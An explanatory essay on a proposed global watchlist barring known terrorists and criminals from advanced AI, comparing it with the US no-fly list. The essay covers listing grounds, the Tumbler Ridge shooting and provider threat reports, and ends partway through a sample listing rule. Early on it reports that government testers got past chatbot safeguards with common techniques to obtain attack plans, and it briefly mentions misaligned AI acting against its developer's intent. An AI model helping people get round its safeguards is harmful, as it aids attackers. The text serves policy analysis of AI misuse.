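# Barring known bad actors from AGI and ASI with a global watchlist

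## What the proposal is and where it comes from

A global AI watchlist would be a shared list of people and organisations whom every company offering highly capable AI would refuse to serve, much as airlines refuse passengers on a no-fly list. The purpose would be to keep known terrorists, criminal groups and other dangerous users from getting AI's help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. No such list exists, and nobody seems to have published a full design for one. There are partial proposals, all recent, and companies and governments have built working parts for narrower purposes.

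### The harm in view

The case for keeping certain people away from advanced AI starts from the concern that it could make those who already want to do harm more capable of doing it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, argue that AI could give a single user weapons expertise and a large workforce, so more people would be able to cause severe harm. It could also help attackers escape surveillance, though it may help the police too. They single out biology as especially hard to defend against, because pathogens are contagious and the barrier to entry is relatively low. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add a strategic reason to focus on access. Rival states can deter one another by threatening sabotage, but terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable,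 so it is safer to limit what they can do.

Evidence on how far today's models already help such people has changed quickly. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that existing models did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. A year later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), each of the four produced information in less than 12 hours that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The platforms' safeguards responded with refusals, deletions or account suspensions, but the testers got round them with common techniques. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism also got seriously dangerous answers from AI models by asking a series of questions, as McElroy (2026)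 reported in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*. GAO verified that the information it obtained was sufficient for an attack, but that does not show how much a determined attacker would gain over older sources.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also documented actual misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company also blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development.

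Unlike refusals and filters, which respond to what a user asks, a watchlist would check who the user is, so rewording a request would not help a listed person. Relying on identity is also its main weakness, because GAO's testers would presumably have passed a check against known terrorists, and so would many people planning a first attack.

### Systems, providers and lists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, a definition close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by an international network of futures researchers, instead defines ASI as an AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own purposes. Such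 a system would have no users in the ordinary sense, so a watchlist of barred users would have no effect on it. The proposal therefore applies only to systems that still do what a user asks, however capable they are. It addresses what Shah and colleagues call misuse, where a person has the bad intent, but not what they call misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.

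A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. Users reach a closed model only through the provider's servers, so the provider can turn a particular person away. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and run it on their own hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse a public release of weights. Providers could apply a watchlist only to closed models, and its value would depend partly on how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

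A watchlist names people or organisations whom a provider must refuse or examine more closely, and everyone else gets access. An allowlist admits only vetted users. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US administration had approved. The company called the restriction temporary and said it should not become the long-term default.

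Both kinds of list depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which the law requires banks to carry out to establish who a customer is and what risk they pose. A provider that knows a user only by an email address cannot tell whether that user's name is on a list.

### The partial proposals

In 2023, the Millennium Project put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts and prominent thinkers from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia, who chose which ones to answer. Question 16, on how to reduce or prevent the use of AGI by organised crime and terrorism, drew ten answers. The material came from interviews, written replies and the experts' online statements, so the answers show a range of opinion and are not a poll. None of the ten asked for a list of named users, though two made suggestions along those lines.

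An anonymous respondent from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wanted governments to join a treaty tied to international criminal law and to Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate. Interpol would enforce the law with governments' support, and international standards bodies would write the technical rules needed to make the treaty work. This plan leaves open whom Interpol would act against and how an AI provider would learn their names.

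The other, also anonymous, was a retired OECD specialist in existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. This respondent thought that policing access to the capabilities for creating such a risk might become the most important part of international crime prevention. In the respondent's view, the greatest danger might come from doomsday cults that would welcome human extinction, and the best defence, though imperfect, would be a social norm strong enough that people report suspicious activity around them. The respondent feared that such groups would build their own ASI, rather than use a company's. Policing this would also have to cover hardware and expertise, so a list of barred users could be only a small part of it.

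Other respondents favored different measures. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute proposed restrictions on the sale and use of AGI, penalties for breaking them, and intelligence sharing between countries. Dale Moore, an AI consultant to the US Department of Defense, thought the only viable approach was to have good AI systems patrol for errant ones.

Ben Goertzel rejected the premise. He heads SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform, so he has a stake in the answer. He thinks the largest criminal and terrorist organisations on the planet are divisions of the US, Chinese and Russian governments, and that the remedy is to develop AI that no large government or corporation controls. He cited the internet and Linux as models, conceding that criminals use both but saying that good people do too and outnumber them. Asked separately about enforcement, he replied that reaching a given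 level of intelligence takes fewer and fewer computers as AI advances, and that people can log on to decentralised networks from anywhere. He concluded that governments could not control AGI without "hardcore fascism".

The argument from numbers is persuasive where one bad user can do only limited damage, as is mostly the case with Linux. It is much weaker for biology if Shah and colleagues are right that attackers have the advantage there, because many well-meaning users may be unable to undo one release of a pathogen. The argument about enforcement is stronger, but mainly for open systems, since the provider of a closed model can turn a customer away without anyone policing the world's computers. Goertzel's distrust of whoever controls access is harder to answer, and it applies to any watchlist a government would keep. In The Millennium Project's follow-up survey, *Requirements for Global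 Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 73% of respondents gave top ratings to a rule that AGIs must not allow operation by unauthorised persons, but this leaves open who would authorise them.

Shah and colleagues made a more concrete suggestion in their April 2025 paper. They consider giving only vetted users access to dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate research and attacks. Removing such a capability from a model could make it useless to legitimate researchers, while leaving the capability open to everyone would let attackers use it. The developer would first decide which uses deserve access, and could ask applicants to state what they intend to do, as many academic institutions do with scientists who conduct dual-use research.

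The developer would then examine the applicant, and for this step the paper borrows from two industries. US banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, which includes finding out whether the customer appears on any list of known or suspected terrorists. For riskier customers they look further, into hidden owners, press reports of crime and past transactions. Companies that make DNA to order have US guidance telling them to verify that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. By analogy, an AI developer could:

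- ask for government-issued identification;
- check known terrorist lists and media reports;
- go through the user's past queries, to judge whether this person has a safe record or is likely to try to undermine the safeguards.

The paper argues mainly by analogy. It calls vetting a relatively mature idea in other industries but gives no figures for how often a bank's check against a terrorist list stops a terrorist. It does note that once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers adapted by splitting theirs up. The scheme is also narrower than a global watchlist. In one version, the system would check permission only when a user tried to reach a dangerous capability, so most people would never notice it. The paper also describes vetting by individual developers, with no common register of refusals, so an applicant rejected by one company could try another.

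Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar checks, adding that verified identity makes bans last. Someone banned from an anonymous account can open another, but a user who had to prove an identity must pass the same check again. They also want a programme for sharing information about employees who present high security risks and have been dismissed by AI developers. This would in effect be a shared list of named people, though it would cover former staff rather than customers.

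The nearest thing to a global list is a proposal to screen customers who rent computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that cloud companies verify anyone who rents enough to train the most powerful models, using identity checks that draw on US and UN sanctions lists and unspecified "global watchlists". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had earlier recommended know-your-customer checks for such companies to the US government. Neither scheme would cover someone who only sends questions to a finished model.

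### What exists today

Providers already ban people, but each does so independently. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Dataconomy's *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reports that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes.

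AI companies share some information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic also passed on intelligence from its recent cases to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) sees a need for clearer frameworks and protections before companies will share more. Warning other companies about a threat is also a weaker measure than instructing them to refuse a customer.

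Governments keep sanctions lists. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two, one kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control and the other by the UN Security Council. Both name people and organisations, and officials add and remove entries, but neither was designed with access to AI models in mind.

Identity checks are less consistent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety plans, quotes one plan that includes know-your-customer (KYC) screening for users "with high output needs". The reviewers gave that plan 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

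### The decisions a designer would face

Anyone combining these parts into one list would first have to decide how much of the no-fly model to copy, since an airline sees a passenger's identity document but an AI provider may see only an email address. They would then have to decide whether to list only convicted terrorists or also suspects, banned users, companies and state agencies, and what evidence to require. They would also need to match the listed names to real users without too many false matches, in which a provider mistakes a user for a listed person.

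The block has to withstand ban evasion, in which a banned user returns through another account, person or service. The designer must also decide what to do about open-weight models. A list-keeper must add names, remove them and answer for errors. That role could go to AI companies acting jointly, national governments or an international organisation. People on the list, and people whom a provider has mistaken for them, will need redress, a way to have the decision reviewed. The designer should also ask whether a watchlist is the right instrument, or whether providers would do better to offer the most dangerous capabilities only to users they have vetted.

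## How the no-fly list works and what carries over to AI

The no-fly list is a small part of a much larger US database, the terrorist watchlist. The government created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pool what its agencies knew about possible terrorists. The FBI's Threat Screening Center maintains the watchlist. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), federal agencies now consult it for flights, visas, passports, security clearances and firearms background checks, and local police consult it at traffic stops.

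### From nomination to refused boarding

Suppose a US embassy reports that a man abroad may belong to a terrorist cell. An intelligence agency reviews the report and nominates him for the watchlist. The nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of people with links to international terrorism. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. If the case concerned purely domestic terrorism, the FBI alone would investigate and nominate him.

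The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision. The nominating agency must point to specific information that creates a "reasonable suspicion" that the man has engaged in terrorism, is doing so or intends to. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), this includes preparing for terrorism or aiding it. The agency must also supply enough identifying details for the centre to recognise him later. If the centre accepts the nomination, it adds his name, date of birth and any photographs, fingerprints or iris scans to the watchlist, which is sensitive but unclassified. The evidence against him stays in the classified database, so the centre can share his identity without exposing its sources.

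The centre also decides which part of the watchlist he belongs in. GAO describes five parts, with these effects on US citizens and permanent residents:

| Part of the watchlist | Who goes on it | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable suspicion standard and a stricter test of the threat they pose | They may not board any flight to, from or over the US |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra screening at the airport, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
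| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | Much the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | Permanent residents may be refused entry or citizenship |
| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to someone who does | They may lose benefits such as faster airport security |

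The centre can put the man on the No Fly List only if it also finds that he threatens to commit terrorism against an aircraft, US territory or a US government facility abroad, or that he threatens to commit a violent act of terrorism anywhere and is capable of doing so.

The last step is to compare passengers with the list. *Just How Much Does That Cost, Anyway?* (Holmes, 2009) describes an older arrangement in which the government regularly sent airlines an updated list and the airlines checked passengers' names against it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, now receives the lists from the centre and screens passengers against them. If the man's details match the No Fly List, he cannot board. Nobody will have told him beforehand, because the government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the watchlist.

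### How large the lists have become

The no-fly list had 16 names on 11 September 2001. It had about 10,000 by early 2011 and about 21,000 a year later, roughly 500 of them Americans, according to government figures in Security Magazine's *No-Fly List More Than Doubled in Past Year* (2012). The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014), citing leaked documents, gives a total of 47,000 for 2013. In 2016 Senator Dianne Feinstein put the number at about 81,000, including fewer than 1,000 US citizens, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. No later official count seems to be public.

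Figures from before 2011 are hard to reconcile with these. Holmes cites reports of more than 755,000 names, which appears to be the size of the wider watchlist, and says a clean-up had left about 40,000 on the no-fly list. But The Intercept reports the no-fly list grew more than tenfold under President Obama, to 47,000, which implies fewer than 5,000 people in early 2009. Some of the counts may be of names and others of people, since officials entered several English spellings of a single Arabic name.

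The wider watchlist grew from about 120,000 people to 1.16 million by 2017, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). The 2 million in that title comes from a CBS investigation. The centre publishes no count, and a federal oversight board has since given a much lower figure, 1.1 million. Officials told CBS that some people should probably come off the list, but that the centre lacks the staff to audit every file regularly.

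A policy change can also enlarge the watchlist quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration designated ten drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says the National Counterterrorism Center added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to its classified database within a month. An AI list built on the US watchlist could therefore bar many people for reasons that have little to do with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

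### What the no-fly list costs

The government does not publish the total cost of the no-fly list, so Holmes estimated it from press reports, congressional testimony and budget documents, then asked people close to the programme whether his numbers looked reasonable. His estimates covered staff, government and airline technology, airport police, lawsuits, diverted flights and the time of passengers stopped by mistake. The low, middle and high totals were about $51 million, $89 million and $161 million a year. He put the total since September 2001 at roughly $300 million to $966 million, with a middle estimate of $536 million.

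Mistakes and diversions make up a small share of these totals, but they affect people who are not on any list. In April 2005 the US government ordered a KLM flight from Amsterdam to Mexico to turn back because two passengers were barred from US territory. The plane had been in the air for more than four hours, and the 278 passengers arrived about a day late. The authorities questioned the two men but did not arrest them.

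Holmes's staff costs look too low by a factor of five. His low estimate assumes 250 full-time workers, plus 500 who spend a quarter of their time on the list, at $100,000 a year each. That comes to $37.5 million a year, but his total includes only $7.5 million. His middle and high estimates have the same gap. With the staff costs from his formula, the total would be about $81 million to $331 million a year.

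To compare costs with benefits, Holmes took an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that an attack on one airliner could cost the US economy about $15 billion, mostly through indirect effects. The list pays for itself if

*reduction in the yearly probability of an attack × $15 billion ≥ yearly cost of the list.*

By his figures, the list would have to cut the probability by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points a year. The higher staff costs raise that range to about 0.5 to 2.2 points.

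Holmes's range is how likely an attack must be each year for the list to justify its cost, but he points out that this holds only if the list alone could stop the attack. If the list stopped one attack in ten, the yearly probability would have to be ten times higher, or 3% to 11% on his figures. He does not say whether the list is worth the money, because that depends on how likely one thinks an attack is.

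The same calculation could favour an AI list, because the potential harm is so much larger. If an AI-assisted pandemic would cost, say, $1 trillion, a list costing $161 million a year would pay for itself by cutting the yearly probability by about one in 6,000. But nobody knows whether a list would achieve even that. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people who lose access to AI by mistake, and the cost of checking the identities of hundreds of millions of users. Airlines faced a smaller version of that cost. Holmes cites a trade journalist's estimate that one system for sending passengers' details to the government before departure would cost $250 million in its first year and up to $1.9 billion over ten years.

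### Whether the list has stopped attacks

There is little public evidence that the no-fly list has prevented an attack. Kip Hawley, who then ran the TSA, told the security writer Bruce Schneier that the system stopped people whom passengers would not want on their flight. He said of how often this happened that "several times a week would low-ball it", but he did not identify an attack that refusing someone boarding had prevented.

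Holmes doubts that these people were mostly terrorists on their way to an attack. The FBI had said that it had found no terrorist cells in the US since 2001, which is hard to reconcile with several dangerous passengers a week. Holmes also argues that the government would probably have announced any serious plot that the no-fly list had foiled, because it likes to publicise its successes. It announced an alleged plot in Lodi, California, in 2005 and a plan to blow up transatlantic flights in 2006, before the facts of either were clear.

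That argument from silence is fairly weak. Lodi and the transatlantic plot both involved arrests, whereas an airline can turn away a suspect without anyone learning what he meant to do. Some listed people may also never try to fly. If the list works by deterrence, the attacks it prevents are very hard to count.

Schneier raises a different objection, that people on the list are supposedly too dangerous to fly, yet the government has too little against them to arrest them. This is a fair challenge for suspects inside the US, though police need stronger grounds for an arrest than reasonable suspicion. The objection is weaker for foreigners, who make up most of the list and mostly live where US police cannot arrest them. An AI watchlist would likewise be most useful against people whom a provider can refuse but the police cannot reach.

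The check was also easy to evade when Holmes wrote. A listed person could buy a ticket in someone else's name, show real identification and a forged boarding pass at security, and then board with the genuine pass. A security researcher had put a fake boarding pass generator online, and an undercover reporter in Kansas City had used a fake ID to get into an airport's secure area. Holmes concludes that anyone the list stopped had not tried very hard to avoid it.

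More recent figures count matches rather than attacks. ODNI says its work on the cartels led the US to refuse entry to more than 6,525 terrorists. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the number of watchlisted people detected at the borders rose from a couple of dozen a month to nearly 1,000. Experts attributed the rise to new names on the watchlist, not to more terrorists arriving. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that the border agency expects 12,292 such encounters in 2026, again because of the cartel designations. If an AI provider reported thousands of refusals, the number would be similarly hard to interpret, because it would depend heavily on whom the list-keeper had chosen to list.

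### What an AI list could copy

An AI list could copy much of how the no-fly list is administered. Agencies could nominate people, a central body could apply one standard, and providers could receive identities without seeing the evidence. Separate lists for different levels of risk would be useful too. Providers could refuse the most dangerous people outright and let others use the service with closer monitoring or without help with biology, much as airports let people on the Selectee List fly after extra screening.

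The no-fly criteria would need to change, though. One route onto the list requires that the person already be capable of a violent attack. An AI list with the same rule would miss people who could carry out an attack only with AI's help.

**Checkpoints.** Holmes counts about 450 commercial airports in the US and about 200 foreign airports with flights to the US. Far fewer companies run the most capable closed models, which should make an AI list easier to enforce. But all commercial passengers have to go through an airport, while people can also reach AI models through apps built by other businesses. The company running the model may know only the business, not the people using its app. The US can also set conditions for any flight that enters its airspace, as in the KLM case. It doesn't have that control over AI providers in other countries, so a global list would need other governments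 or companies to join.

Organisations with access to the same list use it differently. When a police officer's database search brings up a possible match, the officer gets an alert with instructions to phone the Threat Screening Center, which works out whether it is the right person. Of the 26 law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed in four states, 12 said their officers did not always report possible matches when they should. The sample is too small to describe US policing as a whole. AI providers would also need someone to call about an uncertain match and a reason to call.

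**Identity.** An air passenger turns up in person, usually with an identity document that staff can compare with the passenger's face. Around 700,000 people a year fly without showing valid ID, according to the travel blog View from the Wing, which gives no source. The blog says that officials ask passengers who have no ID at all about their past to establish who they are. An AI provider could ask for a passport when someone opened an account, but it would find it much harder to know who was using the account a month later, because the person who passed the check could give the password to someone else.

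**Timing.** Airport staff check a passenger shortly before a journey that lasts a few hours. An AI account may stay open for years, so the provider would have to check existing customers again whenever the list changed. A provider that missed a listed user at sign-up could still close the account later, but it could not take back the answers it had already given.

Continuous use also makes mistakes more harmful. A traveller whom the TSA confuses with a terrorist may miss a flight, but someone whom every AI provider refuses could lose a tool they need for work every day. This is another reason to choose extra scrutiny over refusal when the evidence or the match is doubtful.

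**Secrecy.** The US government keeps people's watchlist status secret partly to stop suspects from changing their behaviour or destroying evidence. According to a complaint in an early lawsuit, people could find out whether they were on the no-fly list only by going to court or trying to fly. Trying to fly meant buying a ticket and risking an encounter with the police. A listed AI user could find out at home in a few minutes by applying for access, then reapply with different details until an application succeeded.

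The list-keeper would also have to decide whether providers or the government should check customers against the list. Sending the list to every provider would make it more likely to leak. The US government regarded some names as too sensitive to send even to airlines, which was one reason the TSA took over the checks. If providers sent their customers' details to the government instead, officials could use them for other purposes. Pfalz (2025), in *Report Finds ICE is Using TSA Passenger Lists*, reports that the TSA has been giving passenger lists to the US immigration enforcement agency since February 2025, although it had previously used travellers' information only to check for people on its watchlists.

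**Substitutes.** A passenger refused by an airline may still be able to drive or take a train, though both are slower and neither can cross an ocean. Users can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, so it may be a much closer substitute for someone whom every closed provider refuses.

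## Deciding who goes on the list

The no-fly list relies on official suspicion, but an AI watchlist could also draw on criminal convictions, government sanctions or what providers learn from their users' chats. The choice of sources determines how strong the evidence must be, who can see it and how many people the list covers.

### Four possible grounds

| Ground | Standard of proof | Who holds the evidence | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
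|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Courts, mostly in public | People who have already committed or attempted a serious crime | Anyone the police have not caught or cannot reach, including agents of hostile states |
| Formal designation as a terrorist or sanctioned party | An official finding, usually without a trial | Governments and the UN, partly in secret | Established groups, their leaders, companies and state bodies | Lone attackers, and groups too new for officials to have named |
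| A provider's finding of serious misuse | Whatever the provider decides | The provider, in its users' chats | People who reveal a dangerous purpose to an AI model | People who hide their purpose or use another model |
| Official suspicion | In the US, reasonable suspicion | Police and intelligence agencies, mostly in secret | People with suspected links to terrorism, some of them innocent | People who have never come to officials' attention |

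Conviction is the fairest of these, because the accused has had a chance to contest the evidence. But it comes late, and it can depend on legal details that have little to do with how dangerous someone is. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty to three felonies under a deal that spared him prison and left no felony conviction on his record, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). A list limited to convictions could miss him even though he admitted the crimes.

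Providers' evidence has a weakness, because they usually cannot check whether what a user writes is true. In the same case, the man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, as 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

Government designation works better for organisations than for individuals, and it gives providers names they can act on without weighing the evidence themselves. But governments also designate people for reasons of foreign policy or trade, so the list-keeper would have to pick out the entries that matter for AI.

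Official suspicion is the widest ground for listing someone, and its fairness depends on which officials are judging. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes Chinese users, linked to local police and state security, who used Claude to monitor people their government regards as troublesome. One user got Claude to write guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close surveillance or stopping them from petitioning the authorities. Others tracked Hong Kong democracy activists and organisers of Tiananmen commemorations. A global list that accepted any government's suspicions could include people like these.

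### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to tell the Canadian police, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026). OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only if there were signs of "credible and imminent planning". The company decided that the messages fell short of this, so it banned the account without telling the police.

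On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school before killing herself, as Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The authorities had already dealt with her several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

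OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it had missed her.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for telling the police more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds for flagging someone.

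OpenAI had started work on the new criteria several months before the letter, yet it contacted the police about this account only after the shooting. In March the minister asked the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Whenever a list-keeper changed its criteria, it would likewise have to decide whether to reopen the cases it had already turned down.

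OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. The total therefore doesn't show how much difference the new criteria made or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

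Critics disagree about what should happen next. Giansante wants a legal duty to report, like the duty on banks to report suspected money laundering. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather companies were more open about what they do. Lawsuits may also make companies more cautious. Chiang counts 37 against OpenAI from victims' families and witnesses, and Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, reports that the provincial government has filed its own. A company that expects to be sued for missing a killer, but not for listing a harmless person, will probably list too many people.

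A shared list would have had limited effect in this case. Van Rootselaar would not have been on it if it had used OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. If it had included everyone banned over violent content, other companies could also have refused her, but only if they recognised her, which OpenAI failed to do on its own service. Even without access to any chatbot, she would still have had her guns.

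The list might still have helped by combining what OpenAI and the police each knew. Officers who had already met her several times might have taken the messages more seriously than a reviewer who had seen nothing else. But OpenAI could have told the police about them without a list.

### Whom a provider catches

Anthropic's threat report gives a broader picture, though it covers the most notable cases and not typical ones. The company could often name an organisation. It tied operations to at least a dozen, including:

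- a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites;
- an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia;
- three Iranian state propaganda bodies;
- seven Chinese AI companies that had secretly collected Claude's answers, mostly to train their own models.

Whoever keeps the list could add all of these immediately, but few people would put an advertising agency or a business rival in the same category as a terrorist group.

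Individuals were harder to identify, and Anthropic does not say how many it identified. It knew some by their jobs, such as a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova. For one member of a Russian spying operation, it gives only an online handle, "JackPoterz". It did not know who was behind a campaign of fake political posts in Kenya, and it could not attribute a Chinese anti-torpedo project to a specific person or organisation.

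Sometimes the evidence pointed to the wrong person. One French-speaking hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Listing the account holders would have put the victims of the theft on the watchlist.

The five biology cases come closest to what an AI watchlist is meant to prevent and are also the hardest to judge. In one, a researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. This work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names in all five cases and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

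Listing whole institutions would avoid judging individuals, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless work. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### Why a ban does not show that someone is dangerous

Providers ban people for breaking usage policies, which cover far more than dangerous conduct. Pooling every provider's bans would be the simplest way to build a shared list, but it could add people who did nothing dangerous. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers and found 127 different prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them and OpenAI's had 46. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons, and four mentioned plagiarism. Some developers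 also used their policies to keep competitors away from their models.

Companies have since changed their rules. Anthropic's policy has also covered sustained abuse of Claude since October 2026, so a user can now break it without threatening a human.

Some prohibitions are political. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance from February 2024 tells developers to guard against 31 risks, including subversion of state power. If a global list included every provider's bans, a dissident whom a Chinese company had banned for criticising the government could lose access to American models too.

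The official reason for a ban can also understate the concern. Two of the researchers in Anthropic's biology cases were working on venoms and toxins, but Anthropic banned them for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered. Someone in one of those countries who used a VPN to get homework help could have the same reason on file.

Even bans for the same offence differ in seriousness. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk users, and that how they organise AI to carry out an attack matters more. A provider would therefore have to share its assessment of each case as well as the fact of the ban.

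Such assessments take time and trained people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag an account and trained staff examine the conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. However, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. If reviewers already struggle to decide whom to ban, a list that depends on their judgement will contain hasty decisions.

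### What suspicion should be enough for

Being on the US terrorist watchlist as a suspect did not by itself stop anyone from buying a gun, a GAO audit found. Between February 2004 and February 2010, people on the watchlist went through 1,228 background checks for guns or explosives. The government allowed 1,119 of those purchases, or 91%, because it found no legal bar such as a felony conviction. In 2015, it allowed 223 of 244.

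People who trust the watchlist will find these figures alarming, while those who doubt it will be glad that the government did not use secret evidence to take away a constitutional right. The audits cannot resolve this disagreement because they counted purchases but did not track what the buyers did afterwards.

The case for refusing suspects is stronger for AI than for guns, because nobody has a constitutional right to use a chatbot. But a watchlist match on a gun buyer was useful even when the sale went ahead, because the FBI learned that a suspect was trying to buy a weapon. Monitoring listed AI users more closely could serve the same purpose.

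### People nobody knows about

A watchlist can at best prevent the harm that known bad actors would otherwise have done with AI, because a first-time attacker may not be on any list. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of the total harm that is. The category of known bad actors can also be narrow. The police and OpenAI both knew of Van Rootselaar, but as far as is publicly known, only one of the four grounds, a provider's finding, could have put her on a list.

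AI may make this problem worse. Anthropic found individuals running hacking campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The hacker with the stolen keys attacked 42 organisations and people linked to European politics, got into at least 14 of them, and built a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement. An established spy agency or criminal gang has a history that officials can record, but a beginner working alone may have none. If AI lets more beginners do serious damage, more of the attackers will be people unknown to whoever keeps the list.

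People who hide their intentions will also stay off the list. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because capable users know providers look for it. Some people may not know they are contributing to a weapon. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

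Repeat offenders are a more promising target. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign because OpenAI had told it about people returning to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. In one of the biology cases, the operator of a platform that Anthropic had blocked regained access within days. A shared list would at least warn other companies about such people, though the companies would still have to recognise them.

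### A sample listing rule

No standard rule exists for an AI watchlist, but an invented one makes the choices easier to see:

- Grounds: a court has convicted the person, a government or the UN has designated them, or a provider has found serious misuse. Official suspicion alone can lead to closer monitoring but not to refusal.
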